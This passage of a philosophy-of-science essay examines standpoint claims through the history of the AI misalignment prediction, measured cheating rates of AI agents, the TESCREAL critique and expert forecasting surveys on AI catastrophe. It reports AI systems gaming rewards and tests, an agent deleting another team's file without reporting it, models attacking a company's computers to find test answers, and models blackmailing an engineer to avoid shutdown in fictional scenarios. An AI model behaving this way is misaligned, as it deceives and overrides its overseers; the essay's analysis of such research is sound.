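Okruhlik used Longino's comparison of the hunting and gathering accounts, but Longino suggests a different remedy. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals. People find it hard to notice their own background assumptions, particularly those that all their colleagues share, so they need critics who do not share them. Longino sets four conditions for such criticism to work: recognised places to publish it, standards that both sides accept, a community that changes its views in response, and intellectual authority spread equally enough that nobody wins an argument by rank.

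The 1966 conference met some of these conditions. It had twelve discussion sessions and more than ten hours of open debate, and the participants disagreed about nearly everything. But most of them were men. Washburn and Lancaster's chapter, now the most criticised in the book, was added later, and nobody presented or discussed it at the meeting. Several participants thought the book's title was sexist, but their objection had little effect. Washburn had chosen the title, and Lee, who was responsible for the book, did not feel able to overrule him because Washburn had supervised his doctorate.

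Judged by the same conditions, the later history looks healthier. Feminist anthropologists criticised the gathering theory within a decade, even though it came from their own side. Anderson and colleagues published the page numbers their critics had asked for, though they kept their conclusion.

Longino's proposal does not require any group to know better than another. Okruhlik says much the same about her own account, in which the advantage belongs to a community that includes women's standpoints along with others, and an individual woman has no special authority. Both accounts therefore differ from standpoint theories that credit marginalised groups themselves with an advantage. They also make the composition of a field relevant to justification, since a theory that has survived criticism from many perspectives has better support than one assessed only by people sympathetic to it.

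### What the argument does to the strong claim

Okruhlik's argument means that justification can't be fully separated from discovery. How well supported a theory is depends partly on which rivals it has beaten, and that depends partly on who was there to propose them. To judge whether 67 per cent was the right figure for the hunting theory, a philosopher has to consider how anthropologists came to have only two theories.

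But this does not mean that anyone was unable to know. The anthropologists who were 67 per cent confident in the hunting theory can learn of the gathering theory, recalculate and arrive at 29 per cent, whatever their sex. Something like this happened to Irven DeVore, who edited *Man the Hunter* with Lee. In 1987 he and John Tooby criticised parts of the gathering model and defended a version of the hunting theory, but they also called the model "a healthy corrective". This fits the access version of the strong claim, because what people shared was a hypothesis. It does not support the warrant version, because the difference between 67 and 29 per cent disappears once everyone has the same list of theories.

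It does expose a weakness in the sharing test, because people can pool all their evidence and arguments, agree completely and still all be missing the same theory. Agreement among similar people is therefore weaker evidence than agreement in a mixed group, and anyone who runs the test should ask what the participants might all have left out.

A list of candidate AI risks can have the same defect. Experts can rank 24 risks carefully and never consider a twenty-fifth that belongs at the top. The arithmetic only partly carries over, because most risks are not rivals. A chatbot can both mislead patients and help a criminal, so adding a risk to the list need not make the others less likely, though it may reduce their funding. The argument applies more directly to explanations of a failure. Suppose that patients on blood thinners keep taking the painkiller, and that the twelve evaluators consider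 two explanations: the chatbot sometimes leaves out the warning, or patients don't read it. The evaluators find the warning in nearly all the transcripts and correctly conclude that the second explanation is better than the first. They then spend six months making the warning larger, without considering that patients do read it but take it as a mere courtesy.

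## The prediction of misaligned AI goals and the community it came from

Most of the people who first worked out in detail why capable AI might pursue goals nobody intended had no established science to join, unlike the women who challenged Man the Hunter, who were newcomers to one. They wrote on mailing lists and at small institutes, years before anyone had a machine to test the idea on, and many also hoped to live for centuries or settle other planets. Some critics think this history discredits the prediction. The prediction is a good test case for standpoint claims because engineers can now count how often AI systems do things their developers did not want.

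### From a mailing list to machine learning

The worry about misaligned AI goals is older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the dominance of the machine was coming "nearer and nearer". Few people researched the problem in the next forty years.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded an institute to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that such an AI would not be benevolent unless somebody worked out how to make it so. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to that problem. Yudkowsky had been active on a mailing list for extropians, who expected technology to transform human bodies and minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote there too, and in 2003 he described a machine whose only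 goal is to make paperclips. It turns the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that whatever goal an AI system has, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources. He wrote that without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would, in pursuit of that goal, break into other machines, copy itself and resist being switched off. Bostrom developed this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and added that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine could still have a pointless goal.

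*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, restated part of the worry for machine learning engineers. Developers reward a system for a measurable proxy for what they want, and the system may find a way to score well without doing the job. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its own camera. Amodei and colleagues argued that engineers could study such accidents without invoking superintelligence, though one of the six, Paul Christiano, had earlier written a paper with Yudkowsky.

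Engineers call this behaviour reward hacking, and they soon had real examples. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, Rogero (2026) describes a boat in a computer game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball, which fooled the human judge into thinking it had grabbed the ball.

### Counting cheats

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began to publish cheating rates for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an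 agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

An average can hide a concentrated problem, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario, and never on the other 24, would also score 0.8 per cent. The range still shows that high rates are not simply a result of capability, because Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Rogero found that other tests gave conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. In two of them more capable models generally did, each with one company's models as an exception, while in a third test they cheated less.

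AI systems can also cheat without being asked to. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did not prompt any model to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, but all of them tried to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated checker may miss cases. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be acceptable, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated.

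Some of the organisations doing this counting, such as Anthropic and the evaluation nonprofit METR, have close ties to the community that made the prediction. Others count for more ordinary reasons. Rogero cites the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that its agents tried other commands instead. Cursor, which sells programming software, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts at a coding test by one Claude model. The auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. A company that wants to know how well a model can program has to care about this behaviour, whether or not it agrees with Bostrom.

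In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would deliberately harm someone, which is very different from cheating on a coding test. It used fictional workplaces in which a model could achieve its goal only by doing harm, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

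| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in cases like the test | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the values behind the behaviour | About 3% |
| Examples of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About zero |

In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, with no blackmail or software tools involved. Success on a test so different from these examples suggests that the model learned something fairly general. By contrast, training on cases like the test could lower the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides the problem more than it solves it. A rate near zero on the test therefore doesn't by itself show that developers have fixed the behaviour.

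### From a cheat to a catastrophe

Cawley's headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), is a common inference from these figures. Some evidence supports it. Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers. Omohundro had predicted that a chess robot would break into other machines for a similar reason.

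But these cases involve short tasks and people who could stop the system. In Anthropic's workplace scenarios, the designers had deliberately removed the ethical ways to succeed, which models generally preferred when they were available. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects serious cases of misbehaviour, and in it METR judges that surviving a determined effort to shut it down would take a rogue system well beyond what the agents had shown they could do. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues wrote that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk, but that their audits could not rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action.

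A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm each cheat does. At 0.8 per cent, a million runs would contain about 8,000 cheats. These might all be spoiled test results, or one might be an attack on a hospital. The Decoder reports that AISI warns the damage could grow with the models' abilities even if the rate stayed the same.

So the measurements strongly support the claim that AI systems exploit flaws in how people reward them. They give weaker support to the claim that such systems will have lasting goals of their own, because a model can repeat a trick that training rewarded without having any further goal. One study that Rogero cites, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, came closer to testing for a goal. The researchers gave a model called o3 different beliefs about what its users, developers and grading program preferred, and found that it increasingly followed the grader's preferences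 as training went on. These results don't establish a probability of catastrophe. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on further arguments about what much more capable systems would do.

### How the community works

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe the people who predicted misaligned AI goals as an "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They study four of its activities, which reinforce one another: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI, writing safety papers, and running prize competitions. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends her free time on safety papers from the same forums that shaped her choice of career.

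The community also benefited from a charitable fund at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which paid for many of its projects before the exchange collapsed in 2022. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worried about extinction avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Ahmed and colleagues think that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating these claims". That is a good reason to be careful about treating the number of people who agree as evidence. If a thousand people came to worry about AI after reading the same twenty essays, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the opinion of whoever wrote the essays. But checking whether an agent deleted another team's file doesn't require knowing about the essays.

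### The argument from eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle of ideologies. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their paper.

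Gebru and Torres argue roughly that early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and that transhumanists kept this aim but hoped to achieve it with technology. They point to the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the name "transhumanism" and was a prominent eugenicist, and to the members and ideas that the later movements share with transhumanism. They conclude that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people trying to build AGI, and that those people use the language of safety to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups.

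Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that much of Silicon Valley shares assumptions it rarely notices, such as that AI will be among the most important technologies in history. But Brennan argues it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in enhancing the human body. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement with longtermists is factual. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years.

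Other defenders are blunter or more conciliatory. The essay *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, arguing that having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would not make its author a eugenicist. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* calls the equation of transhumanism with eugenics farcical, but grants that some proposals for a safer future could make inequality worse.

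Gebru and Torres's strongest claim is about the present. Investigators can look directly for evidence of whether people who build AI now hold discriminatory attitudes, or whether their systems now harm marginalised groups. The community's intellectual history is at most a hint about where to look. That history is also more relevant to the ambition to build AGI than to the prediction of misalignment, since the prediction is a reason to build AGI slowly or not at all.

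### When an origin counts against a belief

In 1934, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. Srinivasan's *The Archimedean Urge* (2015) explains why that inference can't be right in general. Everyone's beliefs depend on accidents, such as where they were born and what their schools taught, but an accidental origin does not by itself make a belief false or unjustified.

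The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay reprinted on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that the source of an idea stops mattering once there is enough experimental evidence. Until then, he thinks, people should consider where an idea came from and be suspicious of it if the source is suspicious. By that rule, a reader in 2008 who had only Yudkowsky's word for the danger was entitled to ask where he got the idea.

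Klement argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a belief's origins can matter because sometimes the best explanation of why people believe something is that it is true. Villagers who say the bridge is down, for example, probably say so because they have seen it. A debunking argument aims to show that a belief came instead from a process that does not depend on whether the belief is true. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) calls this an "off-track process", a phrase it credits to Guy Kahane. The post's example is Freud's theory that belief in God arose from guilt over a prehistoric murder. Hardly anyone accepts the theory, but if it were true it would undermine religious belief, because guilt is not evidence about whether God exists. Prescott-Couch notes that such arguments target a belief's justification and leave open whether it is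 true.

Suppose the nurse from the chatbot example distrusts all software, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she would call the chatbot dangerous whether or not it is. By Bayes' rule, her verdict is then no evidence of danger, and an evaluator who was 1 per cent confident in the danger should stay at 1 per cent. If there were only a 30 per cent chance that she would call a safe chatbot dangerous, her verdict would be three times as likely when the danger is real, and the evaluator should move to about 3 per cent. Even if the nurse's verdict is no evidence, the answers of the two hundred speakers would still take the evaluator from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

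If people who loved science fiction and spent years on the same forums would have come to fear misaligned machines whether or not the danger was real, then neither their fear nor the number of people who share it would be evidence of danger. Gray Swan's results would be unaffected, because an agent's cheating rate does not depend on why anyone first worried about cheating. The arguments in *The Basic AI Drives* would also be unaffected, to the extent that readers can check the steps for themselves. But the debunking argument weakens any step that rests on a hunch that the community finds natural and outsiders don't. It therefore reduces confidence in the prediction of catastrophe, which depends on several such steps, more than it reduces confidence in the claim that AI systems exploit flawed rewards.

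A debunker also has to show that the community would have believed the prediction whether or not it was true, and its history suggests otherwise. Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who wanted superhuman AI quickly, so his background favoured the opposite conclusion. As Brennan points out, Gebru and Torres also place the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle, and Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history. Since Yudkowsky demands a halt and Andreessen demands more speed, their shared background cannot by itself explain belief in misalignment. It might explain why both men think AI will matter so much, and a debunking argument against that belief is more promising.

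The community's beliefs could contaminate the measurements through the training data. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved partly because it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story, and had learned from science fiction how AI characters act in such stories. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Essays about machines that turn on their makers are presumably in the training data too, so people who feared this behaviour may have helped to cause it. The count of misbehaviour would still be accurate, but it would be weaker evidence for Omohundro's theory, in which a chess robot would resist shutdown without learning to do so from examples. This explanation applies less well to reward hacking, because the boat that drove in circles was not trained on stories.

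### The critics have origins too

Critics of the field may also be influenced by their colleagues and careers. A researcher whose peers all regard talk of extinction as a distraction from discrimination might have rejected the prediction of misaligned goals whether or not it was true. So might an engineer who owns shares in an AI company, or a professor who spent thirty years working with programs that could barely recognise objects in photos. If so, their disbelief is not evidence that AI is safe, and agreement among many such critics adds very little.

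Researchers' motives don't determine whether their evidence is sound. If an ethics researcher shows that a filter wrongly flags African American English, the researcher's dislike of longtermists doesn't refute the finding. The soundness of Silva and Oduro's counts of safety papers depends on their coding rules, not on what drew them to Sylvia Wynter's theory. Dismissing Gebru and Torres because Torres fell out with the longtermists is the same fallacy as dismissing Bostrom because of Huxley.

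### Outsiders who were not oppressed

The position of the people who developed the prediction seems to have helped them. Yudkowsky had no degree and did not need a university department to approve his subject. Extropians already took superhuman machines seriously, so it was natural for them to ask what such a machine would do. Most AI researchers in 2000 had more immediate problems and probably little professional reason to ask that question.

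Standpoint theory doesn't predict this advantage. The community was outside academic AI, but most of its members were well-educated men in rich countries. The fictional Blanche had to understand her employer to survive, but nobody in this community had to understand machine goals for that reason. Its members had unusual interests and the freedom to pursue them. A position can therefore help people discover something even if it isn't marginalised and they haven't gone through the shared political struggle that is supposed to produce a standpoint.

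The community's position wasn't necessary for noticing the problem either. Wiener, who noticed it, was an eminent professor at MIT, and NIST, the US standards agency, says that AI researchers "have long known" that systems exploit loopholes in their tasks. The community contributed more to the context of pursuit. It spent years developing an idea for which there was almost no experimental evidence, until engineers had systems on which they could test part of it. The concept of reward hacking then spread to people with quite different backgrounds. The Qwen team didn't need a background in the extropian community to see what its agents were doing. This fits the access version of the standpoint claim but doesn't support the warrant or limit versions.

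The same background may also have led the early writers to overlook some possibilities. They mostly imagined a single machine with one explicit goal, such as winning at chess or making paperclips. Few wrote about a system whose likelihood of blackmailing someone might depend on the name of the character it was playing.

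## Probability estimates of catastrophe after the arguments have been shared

Engineers can count how often an AI agent cheats, but the chance of an AI catastrophe can only be estimated by asking people. Their answers range from almost zero to 99 per cent. Several teams have had people exchange their reasons before giving a final estimate. None of the teams set out to test a standpoint claim, but their studies come closer to the sharing test than any of the earlier cases.

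### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They worked on the questions together, and the organisers gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments.

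*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert saw a 12 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3 per cent chance of it causing extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much.

If one group were clearly better at predicting, that would be a reason to side with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI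 progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

That is some reason to trust the experts about the pace of AI. But experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green hydrogen and carbon capture, where the more optimistic forecasts were wrong. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters' short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with how worried they were about 2100.

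### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers thought the tournament had not given the arguments a fair chance. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time for even a smart person to absorb unfamiliar ideas. So in April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

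The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The worried group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers found this group mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

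Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarise each other's views and propose "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. They also argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
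| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or leaves people with very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
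| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the worried group lowered their forecasts of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and another only corrected a typo. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project.

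Misunderstanding does not explain the result either. The participants could summarise the other side's case well. The sceptics also had extra help, including a reading list from the worried side and question sessions with AI risk experts, so they had ample opportunity to find any argument they had missed.

The sceptics and the worried group both expected very capable AI, and their views about the next thousand years were fairly close. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with many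 steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system.

The search for cruxes was disappointing. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average.

This result is strong evidence of how little argument can achieve, but weak evidence about social position. The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how their social positions led them to their views. Forecasts also varied widely within each camp, ranging at the end from 2.4 to 55 per cent in the worried group and from 0.0001 to 2 per cent among the sceptics.

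Opponents in other debates don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported some change in beliefs, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said, in effect, that it was complicated.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubt?

Most AI researchers have not spent 80 hours on the arguments. If they doubt the danger because they have never heard the case for it, their doubt would fit the access version.

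*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, out of 1,090 invited. Their answers fell into two clusters. The first group saw AI as a tool that people can control and always switch off, and thought others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second group saw it as a potential agent that will develop drives of its own.

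Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to know fewer AI safety terms. Only 21 per cent of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. The term refers to Omohundro's argument about the goals almost any AI system would pursue. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", 15 per cent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

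Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which may be true, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, because people read about what already worries them. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

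Field tried to change respondents' minds by having each read one of four short texts, chosen at random: warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase was too small to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the magazine article did. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 for each text, and they read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

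The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point. Sceptics who had spent weeks on the arguments, and could state them, barely changed their probability estimates. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain why well-informed sceptics remain sceptical, though it may explain why many engineers have no worked-out view of the risk.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how everyone else answered and why, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for well-known experts to sway the others by reputation alone. The panel went through three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

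For each risk they claimed to know about, experts estimated the harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. When experts assumed no new precautions, their final average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and about 17 per cent for misalignment.

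These averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. They largely agreed that the typical harm would be substantial, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is. They differed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks such as cybercrime, where estimates can draw on past losses.

If all 120 experts on dangerous capabilities answered, the published confidence interval implies that their estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points. Since an estimate can't be below zero, a spread that wide around an average of 21.5% suggests that many experts gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones.

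The experts may disagree less than their answers suggest. Two experts with the same expectations could report different probabilities if one had in mind a financial loss of $100 billion and the other a million deaths, because the loss is much easier to imagine. The survey form also showed people their earlier answers already filled in, and leaving them unchanged took the least work, so disagreement on a Delphi panel can persist partly because its members are busy.

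### When events do the persuading

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the newest large panel, in which 339 experts make forecasts every month and update them as AI develops. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy. We would expect such differences if profession strongly determined what people can know about AI.

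Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, panellists predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved, probably because both groups had watched AI improve in the meantime.

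By early summer 2026, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70 per cent among superforecasters, 62 per cent among experts and 35 per cent among the public. Groups that agree about an event of this size may still disagree about extinction.

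In the same survey, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Those figures are close to the 2022 medians for superforecasters (2.13 per cent) and AI experts (12 per cent), so part of the gap between those groups may have come from disagreement about the speed of AI progress. Speed was probably not the main cause, because near-term progress in AI capabilities was not a strong crux in the adversarial collaboration.

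### Evidence can push people further apart

Different priors can drive people further apart even when they share evidence, as happened with the nurse and the evaluator. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 0.1 per cent probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a worried researcher starts with 10 per cent. Both then see evidence that they consider ten times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not.

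By Bayes' rule, the sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, or a probability of about 1 per cent. The worried researcher's odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53 per cent. The gap between their probabilities grows from about 10 percentage points to more than 50.

| How much likelier the evidence is if the risk is real | Sceptic | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 times | 1% | 53% |
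| 1,000 times | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

Two people who start with different probabilities will end up agreeing if they see enough evidence, unless one of them started at exactly zero. Before that, a survey could easily find them further apart than ever. In the adversarial collaboration, the final medians were 0.12 per cent for the sceptics and 20 per cent for the worried group, and the corresponding odds differ by a factor of about 200. To reach the worried group's median, the median sceptic would have needed evidence they considered about 200 times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. Few people would expect eight weeks of video calls to produce evidence that strong.

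The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with identical priors cannot disagree once their final probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the theorem's assumption of identical priors problematic. When real people keep disagreeing, at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail, but their forecasts alone do not show which. They may have different priors, one of them may be reasoning badly, or one may doubt that the other's stated probability is honest.

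The Bayesian example also simplifies the dispute by assuming that both people agree on how strong the evidence is. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about this, since they gave different weight to theoretical arguments.

### The same probability, a different decision

The nurse and the evaluator agreed on the probability of danger but voted in opposite ways. Scientists face a similar choice when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough. He said the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

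Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/L.

Suppose delaying AI development would lead to a million deaths because new medicines arrive late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions over a million fewer deaths from disease among the possible benefits of rapid progress. If the delay would prevent the extinction of eight billion people, C/L is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 per cent. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent and the median worried participant's estimate of 20 per cent are both higher than this, so both should support the delay.

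Now suppose, more realistically, that the delay would remove only a twentieth of the risk. The threshold rises twentyfold to 0.25 per cent, so the worried participant still supports the delay and the sceptic opposes it. But a second sceptic with the same 0.12 per cent estimate might care about future generations and count extinction as ten times as bad. That lowers the threshold to 0.025 per cent, so the second sceptic supports the delay.

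This helps to explain why some of the sceptics did not sound very sceptical. One told Rosenberg and colleagues, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that most of humanity would die. That is correct for anyone whose C/L is well below 1 per cent, and for them much of the argument over the exact number makes no practical difference.

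The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Forecasting surveys rely on this division of labour, but the two roles are not fully separate. From 2000 onwards, Heather Douglas argued that values also enter earlier, when scientists choose methods and classify ambiguous results.

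In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change was sensible, but the lower threshold would probably have produced higher probabilities of catastrophe. Before any expert could give an estimate, the team also had to compare authoritarian lock-in with loss of life. Its rubric put lock-in on the same level as a million deaths, although the team concedes that 100 million might be closer.

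### Is anything left for the warrant version?

The warrant version requires a disagreement that priors and values don't explain, and the most promising candidate is the camps' different attitudes to long theoretical arguments. Superforecasters have learned from experience to trust base rates, while AI safety researchers work in a field that began with theory. Perhaps the same argument justifies more confidence for the researcher than for the superforecaster.

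A superforecaster might ask in reply how often long theoretical arguments about the future have turned out to be right. Both sides can look at the same track records, but so far these do not settle the question, since forecasters' short-term accuracy has almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. Two people may reasonably give different answers because the evidence is poor for everybody.

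Trust is another candidate. In each camp, one of the most informative cruxes was whether the participants' own peers would become more or less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. The same news would then justify a bigger change of mind in someone with good reason to trust that colleague. But that reason consists of evidence about the colleague, such as past predictions and careful work, and people can share much of it. This looks like the access version, although in practice it is hard to convey ten years of working with someone on a video call.

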